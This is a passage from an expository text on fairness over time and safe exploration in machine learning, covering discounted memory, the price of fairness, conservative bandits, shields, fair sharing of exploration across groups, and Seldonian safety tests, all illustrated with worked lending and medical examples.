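Fairness over time also depends on when people receive things. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways to send 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In the first plan, one country gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then the other country does. In the second plan, each country gets 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under both plans, so a check at the end passes both. But halfway through the first plan, one country has 40,000 doses and the other has none, so a monthly check favours the second plan.

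To pass such a check, a program needs memory added to its state, such as the running totals described earlier. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough if and only if a machine with finitely many internal states could compute everyone's standing from the history. Such a machine can track which district got the last loan, but not how many loans each district has received in total, because that number has no upper limit.

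A memory also multiplies the situations the program has to learn about. Because the totals don't affect what borrowers do, the method in *Remembering to Be Fair* can learn about several situations from one loan. After a loan made when the totals were 5 and 3, for example, the program can also calculate how the same loan would have affected fairness had the totals been 3 and 5. In a simulation of 40 lending decisions, this method balanced loans between two groups better than the other methods tested, all of which met the same profit target.

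Over thousands of decisions the totals become a serious problem. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting old benefits fade:

Zₜ = γₚ Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is what a person receives at step t, Zₜ is the remembered total, and γₚ is a discount factor for the past. With γₚ = 1 all past benefits count in full, and with γₚ = 0 only the present one counts. If nobody can receive more than 1 per step, the total without discounting can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps, but with γₚ = 0.99 it never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If totals are rounded to whole numbers, two groups have about 100 million possible combinations of totals without discounting and about 10,000 with γₚ = 0.99. The weight of a past benefit halves about every 69 steps when γₚ = 0.99 and about every 7 steps when γₚ = 0.9.

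Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten simulated people competing for two items at each step. Two of the ten consistently valued the items highly, so an efficient program would have kept giving the items to them. The researchers trained each program for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. Full memory worked well in episodes of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 it was no fairer than having no memory. A discount factor of 0.99 worked reliably at every episode length.

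The experiment doesn't prove that programs have to forget. A lender could store only the difference between two groups' totals, which stays small as long as the policy is fair. Alamdari and colleagues tested a memory of this kind.

How quickly a lender forgets past allocations is also a moral choice. Suppose one district gets every weekly loan for ten weeks, and then a second district opens. A lender that remembers everything and always favours the worse-off district gives the newcomer the next ten loans. With γₚ = 0.9, it gives the newcomer only five in a row, which seems reasonable because the first district did nothing wrong by being there earlier. But the totals would be the same if the second district had been open all along and the lender had refused to serve it. The lender would then be making up for only half of the loans it owed. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (2024)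 had already used a forgetting factor to share out courses among lecturers, and there too a smaller factor settles old imbalances sooner. Kumar and Yeoh defend discounting partly by arguing that people care less about distant events, but this doesn't show that people are right to judge fairness that way.

### The price of fairness

If the benefits of fairness come only later, someone has to bear the cost in the meantime. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study this cost in a model much like the lending example. A policy counts as fair if the groups' average scores differ by at most α after the lender has acted. The price of fairness is the worst-case fraction of the maximum profit that the lender gives up to satisfy this rule.

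Over a single round, the fairness limit can eliminate all of the lender's profit. Suppose members of group A always repay, members of group B repay two thirds of the time, and group A's average score starts 5 points higher. Lending to group B leaves its expected average score unchanged, while approving everyone in group A would raise that group's average by 75. If α, the limit on the gap between the averages, is 12.5, the lender can approve only 10% of group A and loses 90% of its profit. If α is 5, it can approve no one in group A and loses all its profit. This is levelling down, because refusing loans to group A does nothing for group B.

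The example is artificial because a few points of credit score separate people with very different chances of repaying. But Jabbari and Wang prove that the price of fairness can be just as high when the two groups are almost identical, if α is small enough and the lender refuses anyone whose loan would hurt both lender and borrower. If 99% of each group are refused for this reason, all the profit comes from the remaining 1%, where the groups can still differ.

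Over many rounds, a decision that loses money at first can be worthwhile. For example, the earlier applicant's first loan lost money on average but could lead to a profitable second one. Scores also have a maximum, so once members of group A reach it, members of group B can catch up.

Jabbari and Wang prove two results of this kind. In the first, the lender keeps lending to people who have succeeded so far. With probability at least 99%, the gap eventually shrinks by a guaranteed amount, and the price falls to roughly the borrowers' chance of failure. However, the result holds only if everyone worth lending to has a tiny chance of failure from the start. If group A's initial advantage is a tenth of the scale, and we take an unspecified constant in the theorem to be 10, that chance can be at most 1%. A borrower who defaults 1% of the time is unprofitable only if a default costs more than 99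 times what a repaid loan earns, so the theorem covers few of the people a lender would have to invest in. The theorem also requires α to be larger than the advantage used in this calculation, which rules out tight limits.

In the second result, the price is zero and the gap can be made arbitrarily small, again with probability at least 99%. But the lender has to make many loans to each person before updating the score. With score changes of +75 and −150 over 100 rounds, the formula requires more than 5,000 loans per person. The theorem also assumes that a loan raises everyone's expected score, which excludes the people whom equal approval rates would harm.

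The simulations are more encouraging than the theorems. Jabbari and Wang simulated a million borrowers for 100 rounds and averaged five runs. A policy of lending wherever scores were expected to grow narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximised immediate profit or either of two policies that limited the gap in every round. The borrowers' risk of failure did not fall as steeply with rising scores as the first theorem assumes, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on that assumption. The ceiling on scores probably matters more. Wealth has no ceiling, so two groups that gained equally would stay equally far apart.

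### Limiting delayed harm without a model

A real lender rarely knows how a loan will affect a borrower's score or savings. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* presents ELF, an algorithm that relies on records of past predictions instead. Each record contains a person's file and group, the correct label, the old model's prediction, and a later measure of well-being, such as the savings rate two years after the decision. ELF also needs the probability with which the old model made each prediction.

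The lender then sets a limit for each group it wants to protect:

g(π) = τ − E[later well-being under π | group B]

If τ is group B's average in the records, the old model is the baseline. ELF tests its candidate on held-out data and returns "no solution found" unless the test supports g(π) ≤ 0 with confidence 1 − δ.

ELF reweights the records to estimate the effects of a model that nobody has used yet. Suppose the old model had a 50% chance of predicting repayment for a certain applicant, and the new model has an 80% chance. If the old model did predict repayment and the applicant later saved 10% of their income, ELF counts this as 10% × 0.8/0.5, or 16%. Averaging such values gives an unbiased estimate of savings under the new model, without assuming how loans affect savings. This requires that the old model had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make, and that the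 same prediction for the same kind of person has the same consequences whichever model makes it.

Selective labels are less of a problem here, because a lender may be able to find out what a refused applicant's savings were two years later.

The researchers tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care. ELF had to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving care, without making the delayed impact worse for Black or white youth. They allowed a 10% chance of breaking this limit for each group. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke a limit. It returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records, but with 4,096 it found one 91% of the time. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the competing methods, and the gap shrank with more data. Methods that enforced criteria such as demographic parity always broke the limit for Black youth.

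That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the delayed impact was simulated. In the main test, the simulated impact was 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) plus random variation that depended on race. A model therefore met the limits if it predicted a job at least as often as the old model did in each group. The competing methods were not set up to do this. The test shows that ELF can enforce a limit on an outcome using only records of that outcome, but it doesn't show how predictions affect the lives of young people leaving care.

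ELF needed more records to find a model when predictions had less influence on the outcome, because smaller effects are harder to distinguish from random variation. Waiting for outcomes may be a bigger obstacle than collecting enough records. A lender who wants to protect savings two years after a decision needs records of decisions made at least two years ago, and the guarantee holds only if loans still affect people as they did then.

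## Avoiding harm while still exploring

ELF learns from records that an earlier model produced. A learner without such records has to produce its own, and a short argument shows why that is a problem:

1. To find out whether an action is harmful, a learner needs evidence about that action.
2. The evidence can come only from trying the action.
3. Trying a harmful action does harm.

A learner that starts with no knowledge can't both learn which actions are harmful and guarantee that it will harm nobody. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) describe the manager of an imaginary company who wants to test new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any time. They call this a "chicken-and-egg problem".

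Every method of safe exploration relaxes some requirement or assumption. Some methods accept a limited amount of harm. Some drop the assumption that an action's effects can be learned only by trying it, and infer them from similar actions instead. Others start with knowledge that somebody else has already gathered.

### Earning a budget for risk

Conservative bandits accept limited harm. The learner may lose reward on a trial, as long as its total never falls too far below what a known baseline policy would have earned. Wu and colleagues require, in every round t, that

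μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

Here μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the fraction that the learner may lose. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 a round and α is 0.1, so the total must average at least 0.45 a round. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying an option that yields nothing uses 0.45, which takes nine baseline rounds to build up. Trying an option that earns 0.4 uses only 0.05, which takes one baseline round.

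The learner doesn't know in advance how much reward a new option gives, so it has to assume the lowest plausible average. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues builds on UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard method that picks the option with the highest plausible average reward. It picks an option the same way, then recalculates the budget using the lowest plausible average for every new option. If the budget could turn negative, it plays the baseline instead.

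Suppose the only new option earns 0.6 on average. With the simplest confidence intervals in the paper and δ = 0.01, the learner can't rule out during the first 100 or so trials that the option earns nothing, so each of those trials needs nine baseline rounds. If results match their averages, the learner needs about 1,600 baseline rounds in all, and after about 700 trials it never has to return to the baseline. Its caution reduces its total reward by about 160, however long it continues.

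Wu and colleagues prove that, for K new options, the requirement adds regret of order K/(αμ₀), up to logarithms. A simpler method saves up the whole budget before trying any new option. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes about 2,000 baseline rounds when the learner plans for 10,000 rounds, and 20,000 when it plans for a million. In the worst case, no learner can avoid extra regret of order K/(αμ₀), even if it has to meet the requirement only at the end. If an adversary controls the rewards, the factor 1/(αμ₀) in their guarantee is squared, which here raises it from 20 to 400. They don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

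The method needs a baseline known to be acceptable, but the baseline's exact average reward can be unknown without changing the order of the regret. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to cases where the available actions and their features change from round to round.

Budgets are harder to manage when actions affect later states. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that going back to the baseline may not refill the budget at once. For example, a lender that tests looser rules for a year may damage its borrowers' credit scores, so that its old rule then earns less than before.

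### Losses that cancel out

A budget adds up gains and losses over rounds, but each round may involve a different person. Suppose the reward measures health, and nine patients get 0.5 each from the standard treatment while a tenth gets 0 from a new one. The average is 0.45, which meets the requirement, but the tenth patient doesn't benefit from the other nine's health.

Like any limit on an overall average, the requirement can also allow harm to a small group. If 100 of 1,000 patients belong to a minority, a hospital could give all of them a useless treatment and the other 900 the standard one, and still reach the required total of 0.45 × 1,000. Continuing like this wouldn't maximise reward, but the requirement would allow it. A separate budget for each group would prevent this, although the minority would need nine times as long as the majority to build up the same budget.

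*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), motivated by health care and investment, applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually receives instead of their expected values. This protects against bad luck, but one person's gains can still offset another's losses. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the expected return of every episode (one complete sequence of decisions) to stay above a threshold, so the learner can't use high returns in early episodes to offset low returns in later ones.

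Online learning in constrained Markov decision processes raises the same issue. If hₜ is the true rate of harm under the policy in round t and ξ is the limit, there are two ways to add up violations:

net violation = Σ (hₜ − ξ)

total violation = Σ max(0, hₜ − ξ)

Suppose a lender with a 5% limit on defaults makes 100 loans under a policy with a 1% default rate and then 100 under a policy with a 9% rate. The net violation is zero because the two rates average 5%. The total violation counts the four extra defaults expected among the second hundred borrowers, who did not benefit from the lender's earlier caution.

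Even total violation can be falsely reassuring. Suppose each round affects one person and total violation grows as the square root of the number of rounds. There would be about 100 extra injuries over 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 over a million. The average violation would fall from 1% to 0.1%, while the number of extra injuries would rise tenfold.

Zero violation means that hₜ ≤ ξ in every round. A learner can achieve this if it already knows a policy that is safe with room to spare. Say the known policy harms 2% of people, the limit is 5%, and a new policy might harm everyone. If the learner uses the new policy with probability p, the limit requires

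0.02(1 − p) + p ≤ 0.05

so p can be at most about 3%. Out of 10,000 people, about 300 get the new policy. If their results show that it harms at most 20%, p can rise to one in six. Once the upper bound reaches 5%, the learner can use the new policy freely.

This strictness mainly slows learning, by an amount that depends on how far the known policy's harm rate is below the limit. If that policy harms 4.5% of people, p starts at about 0.5%. If it harms exactly 5%, the learner can never try the new policy. Before the draw, each person faces a risk of at most 5%, but anyone drawn for the new policy may face a far higher one.

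### Working outwards from what is safe

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's in that round, with no budget for falling short. The learner can still make progress because the model is linear. An action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the same unknown weights apply to every action, so trying one action can provide evidence about others. If every plausible set of weights gives an untried action enough reward, the learner can treat that action as safe.

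Suppose the default rate is proportional to the size of the loan, and a lender knows it is at most 5% per $1,000. If the limit on the default rate is 10%, loans of up to $2,000 are safe from the start. The lender makes about 1,500 loans of $2,000 and finds a default rate of 4%, give or take a percentage point. The rate is then at most 2.5% per $1,000, so loans of $4,000 are safe too. If the true rate is 2% per $1,000, further results let the lender move gradually towards $5,000.

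All of this assumes that defaults rise in a straight line with loan size. If they rise sharply above $3,000, because the repayments exceed what borrowers can spare, the lender will discover this by making loans that harm borrowers.

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to complex policies. They observe that online methods usually don't guarantee that they will respect their limits while learning, and that the exceptions tend to need strong assumptions, such as knowing how actions change the state. Their own method first trains a policy on records. The policy takes two numbers as inputs, a target for total reward and a target for total harm. Actual harm often misses its target, so it isn't safe simply to set the target at the limit. They adjust the targets as follows:

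1. Start with cautious targets that are known to respect the limit.
2. Run the policy, measure the harm, and calculate an upper estimate.
3. Add nearby targets to the safe set, assuming that harm changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the limit is 20, the upper estimate is 14 and L is 2, all targets within a distance of 3 are safe.
4. Test the most uncertain safe targets that might enlarge the set, and repeat. When little uncertainty remains, look for the highest reward within the set.

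If the assumptions hold, the chance that the method ever tries a setting whose expected harm per episode exceeds the limit is at most the chosen failure probability.

Wachi and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks. It kept average harm below the limit in all nine, while each of six other methods exceeded the limit in at least one. The same kind of policy without the adjustment exceeded it in two. In the worse of these, the adjustment cut harm from 2.23 times the limit to 0.77 times, and reduced the reward score from 0.47 to 0.41. All six other methods also learned from records, so the test doesn't compare the method with ones that learn online. Wachi and colleagues concede that a few unsafe runs may occur in practice, because an accurate model of harm isn't always available.

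### Shields

A shield blocks dangerous actions before a learner can choose them. Designers usually calculate it from a model of everything relevant to safety, so the learner starts with some knowledge. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen instead build a shield from recorded data in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The data still comes from trials, but those trials took place under an earlier policy.

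1. For each action in each state, count how often it led to each next state, and put a margin of error around each estimated probability. With N records, the margin is √(ln(2/δ′) / 2N), where δ′ is the failure probability allotted to that estimate.
2. Specify which states are unsafe and which are targets.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability, within those margins, of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This assumes the safest possible choices afterwards.
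4. Allow the action only if that probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.

Like the cautious lender described earlier, such a shield can block loans to a group because there is little data on that group. Suppose 2% of past loans of one type defaulted in each of two groups, and a lender has 200 records of these loans for the first group and 50 for the second. With δ′ = 0.001, the margins are about 14 and 28 percentage points, so the worst-case default rates are about 16% and 30%. At θ = 20%, the shield allows the loan for the first group and blocks it for the second. The lender then can't collect the additional records that could bring the second group's worst-case rate below the limit.

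Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every action the shield allows leaves open a way to continue whose risk is at most θ. This doesn't limit the risk of the whole sequence of actions, because the shield doesn't count risks already taken. Suppose an action carries a 10% risk of failure and a perfectly safe course is available afterwards. A shield with θ = 20% allows the action every time, but a policy that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of failing. If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield allows those closest to meeting it, so the guarantee doesn't cover that state.

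They tested the shield by adding it to two algorithms that use records to improve on an old policy. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, on four tasks: a set of randomly generated problems, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states. The shielded versions generally did better when data were scarce, especially in the worst 1% of runs. In Pac-Man, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever the amount of data. With plenty of data, the two versions performed about equally well.

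Some of that safety came from shielded policies that achieved little. On the frozen lake with few records, they avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. In the randomly generated problems, average reward under the shield started slightly below zero, which means some policies still risked ending in a trap.

More data also made the shielded old policy worse in some tasks, because the margins narrowed while θ stayed the same, so the shield allowed riskier actions. Anyone using the method must specify the unsafe states and know which transitions are possible. Galesloot and colleagues leave its use during live exploration to future work.

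### Who supplies the trials

Exploration that is safe on average can still burden one group while benefiting another. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) shows that ordinary efficient learning does this systematically.

In a version of their example, doctors don't know whether a new drug works for two groups of patients. Its average benefit is in fact 0, while the best existing treatment has a benefit of 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B. A patient who is given the new drug therefore loses 0.5 in group A and 0.7 in group B, so running all the trials on A minimises the total loss.

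UCB does this without anyone intending it. It gives A the new drug whenever the drug's highest plausible benefit exceeds 0.5, but gives it to B only when that figure exceeds 0.7. Each trial on A lowers the figure, so it almost never exceeds 0.7. Baek and Farias prove that under any policy with the lowest possible total regret, the group whose best option is worst does no better by sharing data than by learning alone.

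They propose choosing the division that maximises the product of the groups' gains from pooling data, known as the Nash bargaining solution. It is the Nash welfare of the earlier lending example, with each group's result from learning alone as the zero point. Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead minimise the regret of whichever group loses most. Applying each aim to the drug example, with the formulas of Baek and Farias for long-run regret, gives these losses in multiples of ln T:

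| | Each group alone | Lowest total | Nash bargaining | Smallest worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.98 | 2.33 |
| Group B | 2.86 | 0 | 1.43 | 2.33 |
| Total | 6.86 | 4.00 | 4.41 | 4.67 |

Under Nash bargaining, B supplies about a quarter of the trials. Baek and Farias's algorithm estimates these shares as it learns. It gives options that need testing only to patients whose group is below its share. In a simulation of this example with 3,000 patients, total regret was 4.7% higher than under UCB.

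They also calculated the effect for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients, using a model fitted to records of 5,700 people. When total regret was minimized, pooling data reduced one racial group's regret by 69.2 units and another's by 7.6. The Nash solution changed these reductions to 49.4 and 24.6, and made the total reduction for all three racial groups 0.8% smaller. When they grouped patients by age instead, the Nash solution made the total reduction about 6% smaller.

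A critic could object that spreading the losses across groups increases the total, which rises in the table from 4.00 to 4.41 or 4.67. If those losses are injuries, more people get hurt so that one group doesn't suffer them all. Group A was also no worse off than it would have been alone. Baek and Farias say that whether the fair division is right depends on the application.

Blanchard and Goyal's method repeatedly plans how to test the remaining options as much as possible while capping each group's estimated loss. Groups for which an option is clearly bad do less of the testing. The benefit depends on how many options the groups share, and there is none if they share no options. If 16 groups share all their options, the worst-case loss per group is about a quarter of what it would be if each group learned alone, ignoring logarithmic factors.

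The presence of other groups can even make a group worse off. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) study such side effects, which economists call externalities, in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*. In their example, a navigation program sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Of the minority drivers, 5% can use either bridge and the rest can use only the bottom one.

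An optimistic program tends to send drivers who can use either bridge over the one it knows less about. When it serves everybody, it has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends these drivers over the bottom one. If it served only the minority, it would do the opposite. The majority's presence therefore raises the minority's regret from a constant to the order of √T when the top bridge is faster, and lowers it by as much when the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the results with and without the majority.

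But the harm in this example is small. The difference in reward between the bridges is 1/√T, which is 0.001 with a million drivers. About 2,500 of those drivers have a choice, and each loses at most 0.001, so the total loss is at most about 2.5. Baek and Farias call the example "somewhat pathological" because the difference between the bridges shrinks as the number of drivers grows. They find that with a fixed difference and enough time, the majority no longer harms the minority.

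Deliberate exploration is sometimes unnecessary. Raghavan and colleagues show that if people's circumstances vary enough at random, a program that always picks the option that currently looks best will learn from that variation. Its average regret is close to the best possible, and the harm from the majority's presence essentially disappears. But this requires random variation in every feature of every option. Without it, the program may settle on a bad option and never correct the mistake.

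People who use a system repeatedly can share the burden of exploration by taking turns. Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, consider options whose quality stays the same for a day, such as a restaurant's daily special. Suppose two options each have a random quality between 0 and 1. The first user of the day gets the first option, worth 0.5 on average. The second user gets the same option if it was worth at least 0.5 and the other option if not, for an overall average of 0.625.

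If the same person always goes first, that person is about 1,250 behind after 10,000 days. If the order is random, the typical gap is about 29. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the system can influence who arrives first, the expected gap stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of days. This doesn't help a patient who receives an experimental treatment only once, because no later turn can make up for a bad result.

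## Testing a policy before it is used

A patient who receives an experimental treatment bears the risk of finding out whether it works. An organisation that already has records can reduce such risks by testing a new policy on them first and using it only if it passes. ELF did this for delayed effects. It is one of the "Seldonian" algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues defined by the requirement introduced earlier:

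Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

### What the guarantee covers

As in the earlier example of 100 lenders, δ caps how often the algorithm a returns an unacceptable policy when it is run on many sets of records. It isn't the probability that a particular policy is unacceptable, since any given policy either meets the limit or doesn't.

A lender therefore can't read 1 − δ as the chance that its own new policy is acceptable. Suppose 1,000 lenders run the same algorithm with δ = 0.05. For 900 of them, the algorithm proposes an unacceptable policy, and the test wrongly passes 45 of these. For the other 100, the proposed policy is acceptable, and the test passes 30. The guarantee holds because only 45 of the 1,000 lenders (4.5%) receive an unacceptable policy. But only 75 lenders receive a new policy, and 45 of those policies (60%) are unacceptable.

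Some newer methods limit the average harm over all possible data sets instead. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) concludes that neither kind of guarantee is always stronger. A 5% limit on the average allows a method to cause no harm with nine data sets in ten and a 50% rate of harm with the tenth. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 and a 5% limit couldn't exceed its limit that often, but it could cause 5% harm with 95 data sets in 100 and 100% harm with the other five, for an average of nearly 10%.

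### Choosing a candidate and testing it

Most Seldonian algorithms work in four steps:

1. Split the records at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate, which the true value exceeds with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

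The third step guarantees that the chance of returning an unacceptable policy is at most δ, however badly the algorithm chooses its candidate. A poor choice only makes the algorithm more likely to return "no solution found".

A good candidate must therefore be likely to pass as well as perform well. In one of their prediction algorithms, Thomas and colleagues use 20% of the records to choose the candidate and 80% to test it. During the search, the algorithm uses the number of records set aside for the test to predict the bound each policy would get. It ranks the policies predicted to pass by their accuracy. It scores all other policies lower, but gives better scores to those closer to passing so that the search can move towards the limit. A version based on Student's t-test, a standard method for calculating a margin of error for an average, doubles the predicted margin as a precaution.

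The records used to search for a policy must stay separate from those used to test it, because a search tends to select policies that look good by luck. Suppose the limit on a gap is 0.10, and the lender considers 100 policies whose true gap is 0.12. If each estimate is typically off by 0.02 and the errors are independent, the lowest estimate will be about 0.07. On fresh records, that policy's estimated gap will average 0.12.

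### A test with Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose a lender wants group B's refusal rate to be no more than 0.10 above group A's. The lender can measure the difference by applying the candidate policy to the applications it set aside. Each outcome is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than

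√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with probability at most δ. The same margin applies in the other direction. The lender needs an upper bound for B and a lower bound for A, so it splits δ = 0.05 into 0.025 for each. If the measured gap is 0.02, the results are:

| People in A and B | Margin for A | Margin for B | Upper bound on the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 100 | 0.043 | 0.136 | about 0.20 | no solution found |
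| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.043 | about 0.106 | no solution found |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.030 | about 0.081 | candidate returned |

In the first row, the margin for B alone exceeds the limit, so more records about A wouldn't help. Even if the lender knew A's refusal rate exactly, it would need 289 people in B to pass a candidate with a measured gap of 0.02. With 100, the candidate passes only if its measured refusal rate is about 8 points lower in B than in A. Searching for a candidate that passes may therefore unintentionally favour B. If the lender limits the gap in both directions, no candidate can pass.

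The result also depends on which test the lender uses. The lender can apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two averages, using the whole of δ. With 1,000 people in each group, the upper bound is then about 0.075, and the candidate passes. The lender must choose between these tests before seeing the results, because running both and keeping the one that passes would raise the chance of error. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm instead pairs people in one group with people in the other, so with groups of 1,000 and 100 it forms only 100 pairs and ignores 900 people.

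### Approximate tests

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of outcomes within a known range, so it gives a cautious margin. Student's t-test usually gives a smaller margin, but it assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian", and defend them partly by arguing that scientists use the same approximations even in high-risk medical research.

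This difference can decide whether a candidate passes. Suppose the candidate refuses 20% of 1,000 people in A and 22% of 100 people in B. A t-test gives an upper bound of about 0.09 on the difference in refusal rates, so the candidate that failed badly in the table now passes.

The approximation can be very inaccurate when harms are rare. Suppose a treatment seriously harms 2% of patients, the limit is 1%, and the hospital has 100 records. There is a 13% chance that none of the records contains a serious harm. If so, every outcome is the same, so the t-test calculates a margin of zero and passes the treatment. The test therefore has a 13% chance of passing a treatment that exceeds the limit, although that chance is supposed to be at most 5%.

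For yes-or-no outcomes, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this error and is less cautious than Hoeffding's inequality. With no harms in 100 records, it gives an upper bound of about 3%, compared with 12% from Hoeffding. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on programs that recommend clinical actions, uses this bound. Showing that the rate is below 1% still takes 299 records with no harms.

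### Many candidates and the same records

The guarantee also fails if a lender tests many policies on the same held-out records and keeps one that passes. Suppose 100 policies are all just over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 99.4%. Results from the same records are usually correlated, which lowers this figure, but the lender can't rely on the reduction.

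If the list of policies is fixed in advance, the lender can divide δ among them. The chance that any unacceptable policy passes is then at most δ, however the results are related. This needs less extra data than one might expect, because δ enters Hoeffding's margin only through a logarithm. These are the numbers of people per group that the lender needs to pass a policy with a measured gap of 0.02:

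| Policies on the list | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,153 |
| 27 | 2,183 |
| 1,000 | 3,312 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,471 |

Dividing δ doesn't work directly for a policy with adjustable numerical settings, because there are infinitely many possible policies. Most of these algorithms therefore use separate data to choose one candidate.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* divides the allowed probability of failure among groups as well as policies. With ten policies, four safety groups and one further requirement, a total of 0.05 leaves 0.001 for each test. All the bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 0.95, so the user may choose the best of the policies that pass, even using the same records as the safety tests. The guarantee does not cover how well the chosen policy performs.

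A failed test can cause the same problem less obviously. A lender who gets "no solution found" may adjust the policy and run the test again. The new candidate then depends on what the lender learned from the held-out records, and *Certify, Report, or Refuse* warns that adding candidates after a failed test requires a new argument for the guarantee. Using new records solves only part of the problem. If a lender tries ten policies just over the limit, each on new records with δ = 0.05, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. To keep the total at 5%, the lender must divide that 5% among all the attempts, for example by using δ = 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the second, and so on.

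### RobinHood and limits written as formulas

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to limits on quantities that aren't averages, such as the ratio of two approval rates. RobinHood, the contextual bandit algorithm of Metevier and colleagues, handles these limits by combining the ranges for the basic quantities in the user's formula, as described earlier.

Suppose B's approval rate must be at least 0.8 times A's. In the held-out data, the rates are 0.60 for A and 0.54 for B, a ratio of 0.90. If the bounds are 0.56 to 0.64 for A and 0.50 to 0.58 for B, the ratio could be as low as 0.50/0.64, or about 0.78. That is below 0.8, so RobinHood can't rule out a violation and the candidate fails.

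This method works for almost any formula, but it can give wider bounds than necessary when a quantity appears twice. For example, a user could write the relative gap between the groups as (A − B)/A or as the equivalent 1 − B/A. Calculated step by step, the first version has an upper bound of 0.14/0.56 = 0.25, because the calculation uses A's highest value in the numerator and its lowest value in the denominator. The second has an upper bound of 0.22. If the limit were 0.23, the same policy would fail with the first version and pass with the second.

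RobinHood widens the bounds while it searches for a candidate policy, because the search may overfit the candidate to the records it uses. It uses the ordinary bounds in the safety test, once the candidate is fixed.

Metevier and colleagues prove two theorems about RobinHood. The first, the Seldonian guarantee, is that for each limit gᵢ, the chance of returning a policy that violates it is at most δᵢ. The second is that the chance of returning an acceptable policy approaches 1 as the number of records grows without bound, which rules out an algorithm that always answers "no solution found". The second theorem doesn't give the number of records needed, and it assumes that an acceptable policy exists. One of the paper's reviewers called that assumption very strong, but some version of it is unavoidable, since "no solution found" is the right answer when no policy meets the limits.

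They tested RobinHood on three tasks:

- **Tutoring.** A program chose tutorials for the participants in a user study. The limits compared the expected reward of male and female students under the new policy with each group's average in the records.
- **Loan approval.** A program approved or refused applicants in a set of German credit records, subject to standard limits on differences between the sexes.
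- **Recidivism.** A program predicted reoffending from criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had released. The limit concerned the difference between the rates of one prediction for white and Black defendants.

The comparison methods included POEM and OffsetTree, which learn rewarding policies from logged data without any fairness limit, and a simpler "naive" fair bandit without RobinHood's guarantee. RobinHood found policies that met the limits and earned rewards competitive with the other methods. As the number of records grew, the other methods broke the limits less often, until their failure rates were close to RobinHood's. This may have happened because the most rewarding policies in these tasks also met the limits. If so, the safety test mattered mainly when there were few records.

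A reviewer also objected to the claim that RobinHood returns "fair" policies. The algorithm shows that a policy has certain statistical properties, but whether the policy is fair also depends on how people built it and where they use it. The objection is reasonable and applies to every method in this section.

Thomas and colleagues ran a similar comparison with classifiers. They used the records of Brazilian students described earlier to predict whether a student's average grade would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness between the sexes. They ran 250 trials for each amount of data, and the Seldonian classifiers broke their limits in fewer than 5% of trials at every amount. Two established methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often broke the limits when data were scarce, even under definitions they were built to enforce. But the Seldonian classifiers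 were sometimes less accurate, and they often returned no solution from small data sets.

### Adjusting insulin for a simulated patient

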